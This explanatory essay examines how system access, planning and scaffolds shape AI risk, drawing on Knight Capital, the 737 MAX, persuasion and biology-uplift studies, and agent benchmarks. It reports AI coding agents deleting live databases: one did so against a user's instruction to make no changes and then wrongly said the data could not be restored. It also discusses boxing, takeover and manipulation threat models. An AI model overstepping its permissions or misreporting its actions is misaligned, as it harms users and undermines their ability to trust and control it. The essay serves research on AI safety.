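The people responsible for checking the aircraft did not accurately understand how much authority its software had. Boeing failed to submit certification documents to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, on changes that included the larger movement, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* also attributes a significant misunderstanding of MCAS to limitations in the FAA's own processes.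 In March 2016, on the day Boeing managers approved the redesign, a Boeing pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the crew manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not determine whether the pilot knew.

A safety assessment of any system can go out of date when someone widens the system's authority, even if the software's logic changes very little. The old safety case was made for a system that could do less.

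The crashes had causes besides broad access. The Indonesian investigators also blamed the airline's maintenance, its pilots and a Florida company that supplied a component, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). Even so, a faulty sensor and a confused crew would have been much less dangerous if MCAS had been able to move the tail only once, by 0.6 degrees.

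### AI agents that deleted data

Knight's router and MCAS followed instructions that programmers had written. AI agents choose their own commands, which takes some planning ability, but they have caused accidents in much the same way.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company whose service lets people create software by describing what they want. He told the agent to make no further changes without his permission. By his account, it then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and told him that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and restored it.

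This was possible because the agent had permission to delete records in the live database. Nothing enforced Lemkin's instruction, so the agent kept that permission. In response, Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

Early in 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online school for data engineers, lost the school's live database while using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another website. The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources according to a written record. To clear up some duplicates, it ran Terraform's "destroy" command against a record that also covered the school's systems. The command deleted the database, which held about two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the data, restored it from a copy about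 a day later. Grigorev's cloud credentials had allowed the agent to delete everything the record listed.

These agents planned more than Knight's router did. Claude Code had a reason for its command, though a mistaken one. A better planner with the same credentials might have checked what else the record covered before deleting anything. But in both cases one destructive command was enough to cause the harm, and issuing it took very little skill.

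Both accounts come from users who lost data, and neither shows how often such losses happen. Agents with similar permissions may complete thousands of tasks safely for each one that goes wrong. Lemkin and Grigorev got their data back from copies that the agents had not destroyed.

### Does a system's existing power limit the harm?

Carlsmith can accept all of these cases, because he is worried about systems that seek power. He says in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that harm from other systems is "more easily limited by the power they already have," and that those systems won't resist being stopped. He compares such harm to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread or to stop the cleanup. He therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to correct the problem before it became an existential catastrophe.

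His reply has two parts, which a rough formula can separate:

harm ≤ the smaller of (the most harm the system's access allows) and (harm per minute × minutes until someone stops it)

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes. If the losses had built up evenly, stopping the router after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million. A power-seeking system could increase the rate of loss by gaining more access, and make the losses last longer by delaying the people trying to stop it. Knight's router did neither, which fits Carlsmith's argument.

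However, a system that doesn't resist can still be hard to stop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists several things that stopping a dangerous process depends on, including the ability to locate it, the authority to intervene, a way to isolate it, and a fallback. Knight's staff couldn't quickly locate the source of the unwanted positions because the account where they appeared also held positions from elsewhere. The crew of flight 610 had a way to isolate MCAS but didn't know it was the cause. Carlsmith's prediction that people would notice and correct the problem came true for the 737 MAX, but only after a second crash.

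The second term of the formula also has no effect if the harm happens all at once. A command that deletes a database may finish before anyone can read it, so it makes no difference whether the agent would have accepted being stopped. How much is lost depends only on the limits on the agent's access and whether there are backups.

This becomes a serious problem for Carlsmith's reply if people give a system great power at the start. Suppose a government allowed a simple program to launch nuclear missiles whenever its sensors reported an attack. The program would have no objectives and would never seek more power, and its harm would still be limited by the power it already had, but that power would be enough to start a nuclear war. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false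 alarm. A program with the authority to launch would have acted on the report, as MCAS acted on its faulty sensor.

The example shows that Carlsmith's claim depends on people not giving such systems that much power, as well as on the systems themselves. It does not refute him, because he says only that harm from such systems is "more easily" limited than harm from systems that seek power.

A simple system can also become very powerful in less extreme ways. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that a system with relatively limited cognitive abilities can become "highly consequential" through widespread deployment or a critical operational role. Many organizations may rely on the same model and suffer the same error at the same time. In a fragile network, one action could set off failures that continue after the AI has stopped. Operators may also expand a system's role over time, making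 its initial restrictions a poor guide to its later power. The 737 MAX is an example of such an expansion, although the paper does not discuss it.

People can often see when a program is simple, which gives them a reason to limit its access. Few would put a program like Power Peg in charge of a country's electricity supply, but people might give the job to an AI system that had planned well for years. Its planning ability would then be part of the reason it had so much access, and so an indirect cause of the danger even if the final failure were a simple mistake. But people don't always wait for evidence of intelligence. Boeing and Knight gave wide authority to programs that couldn't plan, because the programs did narrow jobs quickly.

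Knight's loss and the two crashes are strong evidence that a system with broad access can cause serious harm without planning. They are weak evidence about how often this happens, because they are famous for going wrong, and many simple programs with wide authority run for decades without a disaster. They are even weaker evidence about existential catastrophe, since Knight's loss fell mostly on one company and regulators could ground every 737 MAX. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise says that its argument about limited systems does not show that current or moderately capable AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Anyone making that claim would also have to explain why safeguards and recovery would fail.

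### When people supply the planning

An AI system that can't plan can still do great harm if a person who can plan uses it. Carlsmith's argument is about systems that combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness (an accurate understanding of what gaining and keeping power would achieve). But a person could supply the planning and awareness, so the system would need only the capability.

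Suppose an intelligence agency has a model that is extremely good at breaking into computers but never chooses a target or thinks beyond its current task. The agency's staff choose the targets, decide when to act, hide the operation, and give the model more computers as it succeeds. Stuxnet, the program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site and came to light in 2010, worked in a similar way. Its makers studied the site and planned the attack, and the program carried out their instructions.

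Carlsmith's reply about existing power is not very reassuring here, because the people using the model seek power even though the model doesn't. They can extend its access, repair it when it fails and resist anyone who tries to shut it down. In terms of the formula, they can increase both the most harm that the system's access allows and the time it takes to stop it.

A defender of Carlsmith could answer that planning is still essential because the agency's staff do it, so the staff and the model together have all three of the properties he describes. This is a good answer to the claim that catastrophe needs no planning. But it also means that a low score on a planning test is not enough to show that a model is safe, because the test leaves out the people who will use the model.

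Misuse planned by people would probably be easier to detect and slower to grow than misuse planned by a model. An agency needs staff, money and communications, which can give it away, and laws and rival institutions can act against the people involved. Each person can also direct only so many systems at once, whereas an AI planner could run as many copies as its owners had computers for. But human-directed misuse could become possible earlier if models become very skilled at particular tasks before they can plan reliably over long periods.

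It is less clear that misuse of this kind could cause a permanent catastrophe. If a small group of people used AI to take power, nearly all of humanity would lose control over its future. But past dictatorships have ended because their rulers died, quarreled or lost the loyalty of their followers. Anyone arguing that this one would last forever would need to explain what AI would change, perhaps by replacing the soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers have always needed.

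The intelligence agency's model is very skilled at breaking into computers, so this case also doesn't show access doing harm by itself. It does show a weakness in access limits, though. A spending cap or a read-only setting can restrain malfunctioning software, but the people who control the system can remove the limit whenever they like.

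## How much can a strong planner do with few actions?

Knight's router had wide authority and no ability to plan. A model that plans well but can only write text to its users is the opposite case. Nearly all the harm it could do depends on what people do after reading the text.

### People as the means of action

The case for worrying about a text-only system starts with its readers, who can act even though it can't. A reader can spend money, run a program, phone a colleague or vote. If the system's text changes which of these the reader does, the reader's actions become, in part, actions available to the system. This can happen with sensible readers too, because people usually consult an AI system to act on its answers.

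How much a system needs to influence people depends on what they ask for. Someone who asks how to fix a boiler already intends to do the repair, so the answer only has to look trustworthy. Someone who asks for a program may run it without reading every line, and the program then has that person's permissions. A system that can't run code can therefore have its code run, but only if the user chooses to run it. The system needs to persuade people only when its plan requires them to do something they weren't already going to do.

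People are much less reliable than tools, however. If a plan needs ten steps and a person carries out each one as intended half the time, the whole plan works only about 0.1% of the time, because the chances multiply as they did for the fare search. If a popular system gave the same advice to a million people, about 1,000 of them would still complete all ten steps. But they would be strangers in separate conversations, and a chat-only system learns what happened next only if a user comes back and describes it. So a chat-only system with many users could more easily cause harms that need one small step from each of many people than carry out a long plan that needs particular people to act in a particular order.

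### Limiting channels and limiting abilities

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two ways to limit a dangerous AI system. "Boxing" restricts the channels through which the system can affect the world, for example by keeping it off networks and limiting its output. "Stunting" restricts the system's abilities, for example by giving it slow hardware, little memory or little information. In the product model, boxing lowers access and stunting lowers planning.

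A chat-only model is partly boxed. Bostrom thought the weak point of boxing was the people who read the output, because a very capable system might be able to manipulate them. With stunting, a system weak enough to be safe may also be too weak to be worth building, and its designers may not know in advance how capable it can safely be.

AI researcher Beren Millidge imagines an extreme case of boxing, in which a system with broad knowledge and its own goals can only output moves in noughts and crosses. He thinks it would struggle to escape, though he doesn't rule it out. Millidge treats general knowledge and agency as the two main ingredients of an AI takeover and suggests direct means of acting on the world as a possible third. He counts writing text on a screen as one of those means, so by his standard a chat model already has some of the third ingredient.

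A system that can act only by playing noughts and crosses can convey very little information. If it moves first, it has 9 squares to choose from, then 7, 5, 3 and 1, so it has at most 945 possible sequences of moves, or about 10 bits of information per game. A 500-word reply from a vocabulary of 50,000 words could carry about 7,800 bits.

The game is safe only partly because its output is narrow, since a single bit is enough to decide whether to empty a bank account. The other reason is that nothing outside the game depends on its moves. To judge how dangerous a channel is, a company has to know both how much output it carries and what people will do in response.

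### Does intelligence turn into power?

Some sceptics accept that a text-only system could be extremely intelligent but doubt that this would give it much power. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, makes this argument in a list of gaps she sees in the basic case for existential risk from superhuman AI. That case often begins with the claim that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent. Grace replies that individual intelligence gives a person very little power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The American can do this because of knowledge that other people built up and systems of trade and communication that let strangers work together.

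Grace argues that what an AI system can do depends heavily on its place in society, including whether people employ it, pay it or listen to it. People can refuse to do any of these. She also points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the 20th century, worked on it. She therefore doubts that a system somewhat smarter than any one person could quickly outdo whole organisations. People would also have AI tools of their own, which would narrow the gap.

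A defender of the risk case can answer that a developer could run a hundred thousand copies of a capable model, working day and night and sharing what they learn. Together, the copies would be more like the Manhattan Project's workforce than like von Neumann. Grace concedes much of this. She guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's written knowledge and at coordinating, and she thinks systems with the combined ability of a million modern civilisations probably could take over. But she questions how much ability a takeover would require and how soon anyone would build systems that have it.

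The reply about copies weakens the view that planning is the whole danger, because a chat-only model cannot start a hundred thousand copies of itself. Somebody has to provide the computers and connect the copies to one another, which means giving the system more access.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people should worry about power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, and that "intelligence" only confuses the discussion. The fear is that AI systems will become more capable, gain more power as a result, and leave people without control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep growing, so they want to stop capable systems from gaining power. They say that people who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about doing this and focus on giving powerful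 systems the right goals.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion piece, adds that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a chat model that made itself ten times better at planning would still not have a bank account.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. That objection is mostly about the pace of change. A more direct objection is that the outside limits consist largely of human decisions, and a system good enough at persuasion can influence those decisions, including how much access to give it. In one future Grace describes, AI systems own nothing and can't vote, but they speak so persuasively that people are always in danger of handing them power.

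The answer depends a lot on how persuasive AI can become. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans, particularly teams, at persuading people to act against their own self-interest or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that people already perform close to the limit in both areas, because the remaining error comes from chance. They accept that machines win easily where speed is decisive, as in chess, but think few important tasks are like that.

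### AI against champion debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

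The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to professionals. One group was the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics themselves and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. A third group was canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. Everyone except the ordinary workers competed for a top prize of £1,000.

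| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points on average, and in the first two experiments no individual human's estimated effect was as large as theirs. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

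Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for the source of the advantage. The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in less than a second. In the second experiment, the researchers brought back 43 of the debaters and gave them eight hours of coaching, which included practicing against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. The coaching barely helped, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited some of the AI systems to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed, those systems tied with the coached debaters.

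This comes close to a test of boxing without stunting, because the models were as able as before and only the channel was narrower. The limit removed the AI's advantage but left it about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, so it would be a weak safeguard on its own. The researchers changed length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered more. They suspect the cause was the drop in factual claims, from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, those that made more claims were more persuasive. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

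This evidence gives mixed support to Narayanan and Kapoor. Speed mattered a great deal in an area where they expected it not to. But the AI had no advantage over the coached debaters once both had similar time and space, which fits their view that there is little room to improve on the skill of the best humans.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. On average, people who talked to the canvassers gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

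That is more than three times as much, but it doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. They had already objected to an earlier study in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity. People often donate voluntarily, so such tests provide little evidence about whether a system could talk someone into a dangerous task. This objection applies even more strongly here, since only £1 was at stake. Still, the experiment makes it harder to defend the prediction by arguing that experienced persuaders are already close to the limit.

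The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered the attitude questions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the charity experiment got another £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked to an AI showed no detectable difference from those who had talked to a canvasser.

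A system would therefore probably need repeated conversations to keep someone persuaded, and the experiments didn't test whether the effects of those conversations accumulate, or how many people a system could reach. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people who see a message can matter more for mass persuasion than how good the message is, and that platforms can use identity checks to keep AI systems away from people. The number of people a system can talk to is thus a form of access, which a company could limit. Popular chatbots already talk to hundreds of millions of people each week, so within minutes they together hold 10,000 conversations, as many as a canvasser has in a whole career.

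### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Reading alone can change a person's opinion, but laboratory biology also takes physical work, equipment and weeks of time. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus and gave participants goals but no instructions for reaching them.

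Seventy-seven randomly chosen participants had internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the completion rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time, so it could easily have missed a real benefit.

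There were some signs that AI helped. When the task was to keep human cells alive in a dish, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. They had not planned this calculation in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it suggests that very large benefits were unlikely.

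In one of the core tasks, the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners were poorly equipped to notice. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can show careful manual technique.

### Willing people and able people

A plan that works through people needs someone who is both willing and able to carry it out. The persuasion experiments tested willingness, with tasks anyone could do, such as moving a slider or giving away part of a pound. The laboratory trial tested ability, since its participants had all volunteered and were being paid to try. AI did much better in the persuasion experiments than in the laboratory trial, and much of that gap comes from the difference in what people had to do.

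In the persuasion experiments, participants only had to read the AI's text for it to have its effect, and the AI received every reply and could respond at once. In the laboratory, a model had only the information that participants typed or photographed, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. False claims also persuaded people about as well as true ones, whereas using the wrong material could ruin a laboratory experiment. So the AI's ability to produce a lot of text quickly was a great advantage in conversation but helped little in the laboratory.

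The studies also made different comparisons. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders, while Hong and colleagues compared AI plus the internet with the internet alone. Because the internet already offers textbooks and videos, even a useful assistant may add little. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, while the persuasion experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and used some newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because models are improving and developers could combine them with tools that automate laboratory work.

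Neither study tested a system with a plan of its own. The researchers told the AI persuaders what to argue for and which strategy to use, and the laboratory participants decided what to ask the chatbots. The studies also didn't compare stronger and weaker planners with the same access, so they can't show how much difference better planning makes when text is the only output. The persuasion results could reflect fluent writing and knowledge of many facts, without much planning.

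Neither study included a request that was clearly against the participants' own interests, or tested what happens when a system advises people who already have the necessary skills. Hong and colleagues note that trained biologists could make better use of a model's suggestions than beginners could. Biologists would not need teaching, but they would be more likely to recognise a dangerous request, and there are far fewer of them.

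The studies also leave out the common case of a programmer who asks a chat model for code. The programmer is already willing to run the code and can do so with a keystroke, so the model doesn't need to persuade them or rely on their manual skill. The laboratory evidence is therefore a poor guide to this case. The programmer is still a check on the model, at least when they read the code first, but many companies now connect models to software that runs the code without waiting for anyone's approval.

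## How much of an agent's ability comes from its scaffold?

A scaffold automates what a programmer does by hand when copying a chat model's code into a terminal, running it and pasting the error message back into the chat. Scaffolds can also take over other tasks, such as keeping notes, dividing up the work and checking the result. What an agent achieves therefore depends on the scaffold as well as the model, and several groups have tried to measure how much the scaffold adds.

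### The parts of a scaffold

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven scaffolds for coding agents. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code and the largest have around a million, but most of them contain the same few parts.

The loop feeds results back to the model, keeps a growing record of the task, and determines when the agent stops, for example when it reaches a spending limit. Without the loop, a model can write a ten-step plan, but it gets no results back, so it can't detect that step three failed and try again.

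Tools determine what the model can do and what it can find out. Mini-SWE-agent has one tool, a command line, while Claude Code has 43. Their available actions differ much less than their tool counts, because an agent with a command line can already read, change or delete any file it has permission to touch. A separate tool for editing files mainly makes it easier to edit them correctly.

Memory matters because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, known as its context window. Mini-SWE-agent lets the record grow. Other scaffolds summarise old material or save notes for the agent to look up later, and the agent in OpenAI's Codex maintains a memory that carries over between sessions. An agent can't follow a plan that has dropped out of its context window, so better memory lets it carry out longer plans.

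Some scaffolds add a planning role. They first prompt a model to write a plan without attempting the task, then prompt the same model or a different one to carry it out. A main agent may also hand parts of the task to sub-agents, which are copies of the same model or other models, each with its own instructions and context window. Several sub-agents can work at once, and the details of their work don't fill up the main agent's context window. Aider, one of the eleven scaffolds, leaves sub-agents out on purpose.

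Scaffolds also hold many of the controls on an agent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents, groups tests, retries, permission checks and spending limits into one "verification and governance" layer. This layer can make an agent more capable, through tests that catch its mistakes, and can also limit what it does, through permission checks.

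### Agency in the system

Guo and colleagues define an agent as a model coupled with a harness, and argue that its success, efficiency and safety come from how the two interact with each other and with the task. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues at IBM Research make a broader version of this argument in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), drawing on systems theory, the study of how complex wholes arise from the interactions of their parts.

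Miehling and colleagues say a system has "functional agency" if it can generate actions toward an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. A thermostat only reacts to the temperature, so it doesn't qualify. A language model on its own has each ability to some degree, but they say it represents outcomes only as correlations between prompts and responses. A self-driving car represents outcomes better because it models what steering and braking will do, and humans can also imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently.

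They then claim that a group of fairly simple agents, together with people and an environment, can have more agency than any single agent in the group. For example, the travel model on its own can repeat the common advice that fares are lower on Tuesdays. In a loop with a fare-search tool, it can test that advice by looking up the price for every day of the week, and then change its plan. Miehling and colleagues think that researchers who concentrate on individual models underestimate both what agents can do and how risky they are.

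This argument is theoretical, and someone could accept it and still say that most of an agent's ability comes from the model, because a loop around a model that can't interpret a list of fares achieves nothing. Measuring how much the scaffold contributes requires experiments that keep the model fixed and change the software.

### Five models in three scaffolds

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran such an experiment after publishing his predictions. GAIA is a set of questions for general-purpose assistants that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace used 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next one, and gave every combination of model and scaffold three attempts at each question. He tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 (from least to most capable), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.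 The scaffolds were:

- **ReAct**, a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting
- **Planner-Actor-Rater**, in which one call to the model writes a short plan, another carries it out, and another either accepts the answer or sends the work back for a new plan
- **Planner-then-executor**, in which the model writes a detailed plan without using any tools, and a fresh call carries it out

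Opus answered 56% of the harder questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater, a gap of 28 percentage points. The table gives, in percentage points, the gap between each model's best and worst scaffolds and the gap between the two scaffolds with a planning role, which had identical tools. All figures exclude runs that a software fault cut short.

| Model | Best minus worst, easier questions | Best minus worst, harder questions | Gap between the two planning scaffolds, harder questions |
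|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.4 | 22.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.9 | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 5.7 | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

Starace predicted that the three strongest models would depend less on the scaffold than Haiku and Sonnet. On the easier questions, the gap between scaffolds shrank from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus, but on the harder ones Opus had the largest gap. He offers two explanations and says he can't tell from his data which is right. A poor scaffold may waste more ability when the model is strong and the task is hard. Or the strong models' scores may have had little room to differ between scaffolds on the easier questions, where Opus got at least 80% right with every scaffold.

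GPT-5.5 fits his prediction better. Its gaps were small, and none of the differences between its scaffolds was statistically significant. Some gap would appear by chance even if all three scaffolds were equally good, because the measure subtracts the worst of three scores from the best.

The 28-point gap for Opus is also uncertain. A fault in the connection to Anthropic's service ended 314 runs, all with Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap falls to 14 points. The fault appeared after the software had trimmed old web addresses from the record, which happens in long runs. Long runs are probably more common on hard questions. If so, leaving out the failed runs makes the planning scaffolds look better than they were, and the true gap is between 14 and 28 points. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished, and every missing one involved a Claude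 model.

Starace also gave ReAct a web browser that the model steers from page to page, while the two planning scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. Opus's scores with the planning scaffolds were only 1.3 points apart, so nearly all of its gap is between ReAct and the other two, and the cause could be the tools, the planning role or both. Haiku's whole gap is between the two planning scaffolds, which had the same tools. It did far worse when it had to write a complete plan at the start, perhaps because the rest of the run then depended on a weak plan it couldn't revise.

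Starace had planned to leave the models' reasoning mode on but turned it off to control costs. Reasoning mode lets a model work through a problem at length before replying, which is much of what a planning role does, so the planning scaffolds might help less with it on. He also worked alone, and GAIA's practice questions and answers are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

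### Scaffolds for coding and web tasks

Guo and colleagues collected published results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. An agent solves a problem if its fix passes hidden tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, solved 33.6% to 53.6% of the problems, depending on which of six scaffolds it used. Results for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, excluding the 80.9% that Anthropic reported with its own scaffold.

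This looks like weak evidence that better models need less help. The 73.2% result is for Opus 4, while the other two are for Opus 4.5. The results also come from different teams, which used different settings.

Their figures for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks on a computer's command line, however, suggest that the scaffold can matter a lot. Twenty models had results from at least three scaffolds, and the median spread for a single model was 13.6 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from 59.4% to 80.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 76.4% in Meta-Harness, whose makers used automated search to design it. Changing the model could matter even more. In a scaffold called Terminus 2, GPT-5 scored 35.2% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7%.

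Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They tested three models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, on 642 coding tasks in each of three scaffolds. Mini-SWE-agent gave the model only a command line and stopped any command that ran for more than 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode added separate tools for reading, searching and editing files and had no time limit on commands.

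| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The scaffold made almost no difference to how well GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 performed, and Inkling did worse only in Pi. Cost varied more. For each task it solved, Kimi K3 processed 1.3 million tokens (the units of text that determine what a model costs to run) in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three scaffolds.

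The gaps are much wider for agents that use websites. Guo and colleagues also collected results on WebArena, a test in which agents complete tasks on realistic websites such as shops and forums. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, solved 13.1% of the tasks in a model-only baseline and between 19.2% and 54.6% with different scaffolds. Most of these results come from complete systems that also differed in their prompts, retries and training data, so the scaffold may not account for the whole gap.

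### Why the results conflict

The choice of scaffold matters most when one scaffold lacks something the task requires. All three scaffolds in the test by Dan and colleagues gave the agent a command line on the same kind of computer, so it could do nearly the same things in each. The extra tools in Pi and OpenCode were stored plans for work the agent could already do with commands, and strong models gain little from such plans. In Starace's experiment, by contrast, the agents had different ways of reading the web, and many of the questions depend on the web.

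Differences between scaffolds also look smaller when scores are high. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so a better scaffold could add at most five points. Inkling failed 15.9% of the tasks in Pi and 8.4% in OpenCode, so the better scaffold nearly halved its failures but raised its score by only 7.5 points. Opus had much more room to improve on the harder GAIA questions.

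The gap between the best and worst scaffolds depends on how many are compared, and will usually be wider among ten than among three. The Terminal-Bench figures also come from a public leaderboard, where some entrants had tuned their scaffolds much more carefully than others.

Guo and colleagues emphasise the fit between a model and a scaffold. Starace also found that fit matters, as Gemini's best scaffold, planner-then-executor, was Haiku's worst. A model's best scaffold isn't necessarily its developer's own product. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.6 had its lowest score in Anthropic's Claude Code, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had its lowest in Google's Gemini CLI. The companies may have designed those products mainly for people to work with, whereas a benchmark runs without a person involved.

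Dan and colleagues also calculated that the task accounted for 32% of the variation in success, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation between runs on the same task. These shares depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers chose, so they don't show that models matter nine times as much as scaffolds. If they had included a plain chat window, in which a model can't run code, the scaffold's share would have been far larger.

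Models may also come to depend less on their scaffolds, because developers increasingly train them to plan, use tools, check their work and recover from errors. This would explain the narrower range for newer models on SWE-bench Verified, but not the wide ranges on Terminal-Bench. Given Starace's results, the trend also isn't reliable enough to assume.

### Planning that comes from the scaffold

A scaffold can supply planning as well as actions. So if a scaffold raises a model's score by 28 points, that doesn't show that the model was already clever enough and lacked only access to tools, or that taking the tools away would make the system safe again.

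Asking what a perfect planner would gain from a scaffold, as in the fare-search example, helps separate the effect of new actions from the effect of better planning. A perfect planner would gain nothing from a prompt telling it to write a plan first, a rater that checks its answers, or a tool for editing files it could already edit with commands. If these improve an agent's score, they do so by making up for weak planning.

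By this test, much of the evidence on scaffolds is about planning. Haiku's scores on the harder GAIA questions differed by 26 points between two scaffolds with the same tools. Gemini, also using the same tools in both scaffolds, answered 75% of those questions correctly with Planner-Actor-Rater and 86% with planner-then-executor. Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which an automated process improved a coding scaffold that began with only a command line. Most of the improvement came from new tools, long-term memory and middleware, which is code that runs between the model's steps. Rewriting the model's instructions was not enough on its own. The agent could already do nearly anything on the computer from the original command line, so even the new tools mostly stored plans for actions it could already take.

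ReAct's results on GAIA also show that taking more actions doesn't mean having more ability. On the harder questions, it made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 8.8 for Planner-Actor-Rater and 6.4 for planner-then-executor. When a tool call failed, it still reached the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% and 51% for the other two scaffolds. Some of the extra calls were needed to move through web pages one at a time, but most models got better results from fewer actions once the scaffold helped them plan.

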